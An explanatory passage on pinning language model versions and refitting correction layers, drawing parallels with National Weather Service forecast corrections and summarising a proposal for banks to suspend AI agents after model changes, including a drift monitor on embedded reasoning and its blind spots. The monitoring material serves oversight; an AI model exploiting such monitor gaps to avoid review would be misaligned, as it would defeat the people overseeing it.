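The closest equivalent to freezing a weather model is pinning a language model. The customer requests a fixed, dated version, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of whatever version is current. A correction fitted to a pinned version should keep working while the questions and settings stay the same. The customer gives up the improvements in later versions, as users of NGM MOS did, and can use the old version only as long as the provider offers it.

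A provider's contract and published policies are the rules in force for its customers. Before fitting a layer, a customer should look for four things in them:

1. Whether a dated name fixes only the weights, or also the hidden instructions, compression and default settings.
2. How much notice the provider gives before retiring a version, and whether it can shorten that period in an emergency.
3. How long the old and new versions will both be available.
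4. Whether the new version will still return the signals that the layer reads, such as token probabilities.

An overlap between the old and new versions may matter more than advance notice. Six months' warning does little to help a customer refit the layer if the new version becomes available only on the day the old one is withdrawn. With a one-month overlap, the customer can run an audit set on both versions, refit the layer, and change the model and layer together, as MDL did with the GFS in 2015.

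### A proposal to suspend systems after each change

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes stricter rules for banks that use AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as executing trades. Banks already keep inventories of their statistical models and rank them by how much harm an error could do. This practice depends on a model staying the same until the bank decides to change it, but the provider of a rented language model can change it without any decision by the bank.

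Their rule for a new version has four steps:

1. Suspend the agent as soon as the bank detects the change.
2. Discard the agent's old baseline and its recent record.
3. Run the required tests again and build a new baseline from the new version.
4. Let the agent resume only if it passes.

The paper's proposed rules would allow no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. They would also require the tests for a change to an agent's standing instructions. Nothing in the paper suggests that a regulator requires these rules.

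The baseline represents the agent's usual reasoning. A separate model converts each written chain of reasoning into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the baseline. The monitor then measures drift as

D = 1 − cos(angle between the baseline and the average of recent vectors).

If D exceeds a threshold, a person reviews some of the agent's recent reasoning. If D exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, the agent stops until it passes the full tests again. In the simulation, the threshold for the riskiest agents was about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 11°.

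The threshold depends on the sample sizes as well as the agent. With 500 vectors in the baseline and 100 recent ones, the random variation is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut sets the threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline, with 250 vectors each, which gives only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. The resulting threshold is too low, and it flagged unchanged agents in the highest tier about 90% of the time. Narayanan and Nagaraj avoid this by resampling the baseline at the two sample sizes the monitor will use.

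None of this measures whether the answers are right. A new version could be less accurate while reasoning in much the same style, or more accurate while reasoning differently. Someone using these rules to protect a correction layer would need to add a test with marked answers.

The bank might also miss a change or notice it late. It would check which version the provider's system is running, hourly for the riskiest agents and weekly for the least risky. These checks would miss a change the provider made without renaming the version, so the bank would also need something like the token-probability checks described earlier. Even when the name did change, one of the least risky agents could run on the new version for up to a week before the bank noticed.

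The simulation had 17 agents, with artificial vectors in place of a language model's reasoning. Narayanan and Nagaraj made one agent fail its test, and their rule blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, while the other ten kept running. The monitor also detected drift in every agent where they had added it, but the drift was large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. They didn't simulate a version change, so the results can't show how often the rule would stop a harmful change or how much useful work it would interrupt.

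For the highest tier, the new baseline needs at least 500 samples of reasoning, and people have to review a tenth of them. At ten minutes each, those 50 reviews would take more than eight hours, on top of the other tests. If the provider has already replaced the model, suspending a trading agent for that long may well be better than letting it run untested. But if both versions are available, the bank can test the new one while the old one keeps running, so it doesn't need to suspend the agent.

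The weather service took a more permissive approach with LAMP. MDL planned to keep the affected LAMP forecasts running with GFS MOS, whereas a rule that blocks every dependent product would have stopped them until MDL had recalibrated them. That seems reasonable for a rain forecast with a familiar substitute, but much less reasonable for an agent that can move money.

### Who owns the correction

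NCEP and MDL are both part of the National Weather Service. MDL could test the NCEP model before launch, report the snow error in 2001 and have the old Eta model kept running in 2006. The service could also weigh the computing time needed to keep the Eta against the harm to its own forecasts from dropping it, because it was responsible for both.

Retiring an old version saves the provider money, but each customer has to pay for a refit. If 500 customers each spend 20 hours marking answers, the work takes 10,000 hours in total, none of which appears in the provider's accounts. A longer overlap between the old and new versions lets customers do this work before the switch, but doesn't remove it.

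| Task | Weather service | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Announce changes and keep both versions available | NCEP | Provider |
| Collect the right answers | Weather stations | Customer |
| Fit and test the correction | MDL | Customer, or a vendor that sells the layer |
| Choose what to do at a given probability | Forecast user | Customer |

The customer should usually own a layer that uses stated confidence or agreement among answers. The customer knows which questions its users ask, can mark the answers, and bears the consequences of a bad threshold. The provider could publish calibration results on general questions, but they wouldn't show how often the model is right about one company's insurance policies. If a layer uses hidden states, a customer without access to them can't fit or refit it, so the provider has to maintain it and should release a matching layer with each model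 version. The customer still needs to check the layer's probabilities on its own questions.

Customers who download a model's weights can decide for themselves when to change it. Preserving a language model is much easier than preserving a weather model, which needs fresh starting conditions for every forecast. A language model needs only its weights, suitable software and a computer, so the customer can keep an old version and its correction together indefinitely. The customer is then responsible for the hardware and for security fixes to the surrounding software, and misses the better answers that newer models would have given.

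When a separate vendor supplies the correction, both the model and the layer can change without the customer's involvement. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend giving each set of instructions an identifying code and suspending the agent if the code for the instructions in use doesn't match the approved one. The same check would work for a correction layer. The vendor would record the exact model version used for fitting, and the software would not return a corrected probability for any other version until someone had approved that version.

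The customer also needs a fallback in case the model is withdrawn suddenly, when the contract's notice period may not help. MDL could move LAMP to GFS MOS because GFS MOS was already running. A company could similarly keep a second provider's model available, with a correction layer already fitted to it and a recent test on the company's own questions.
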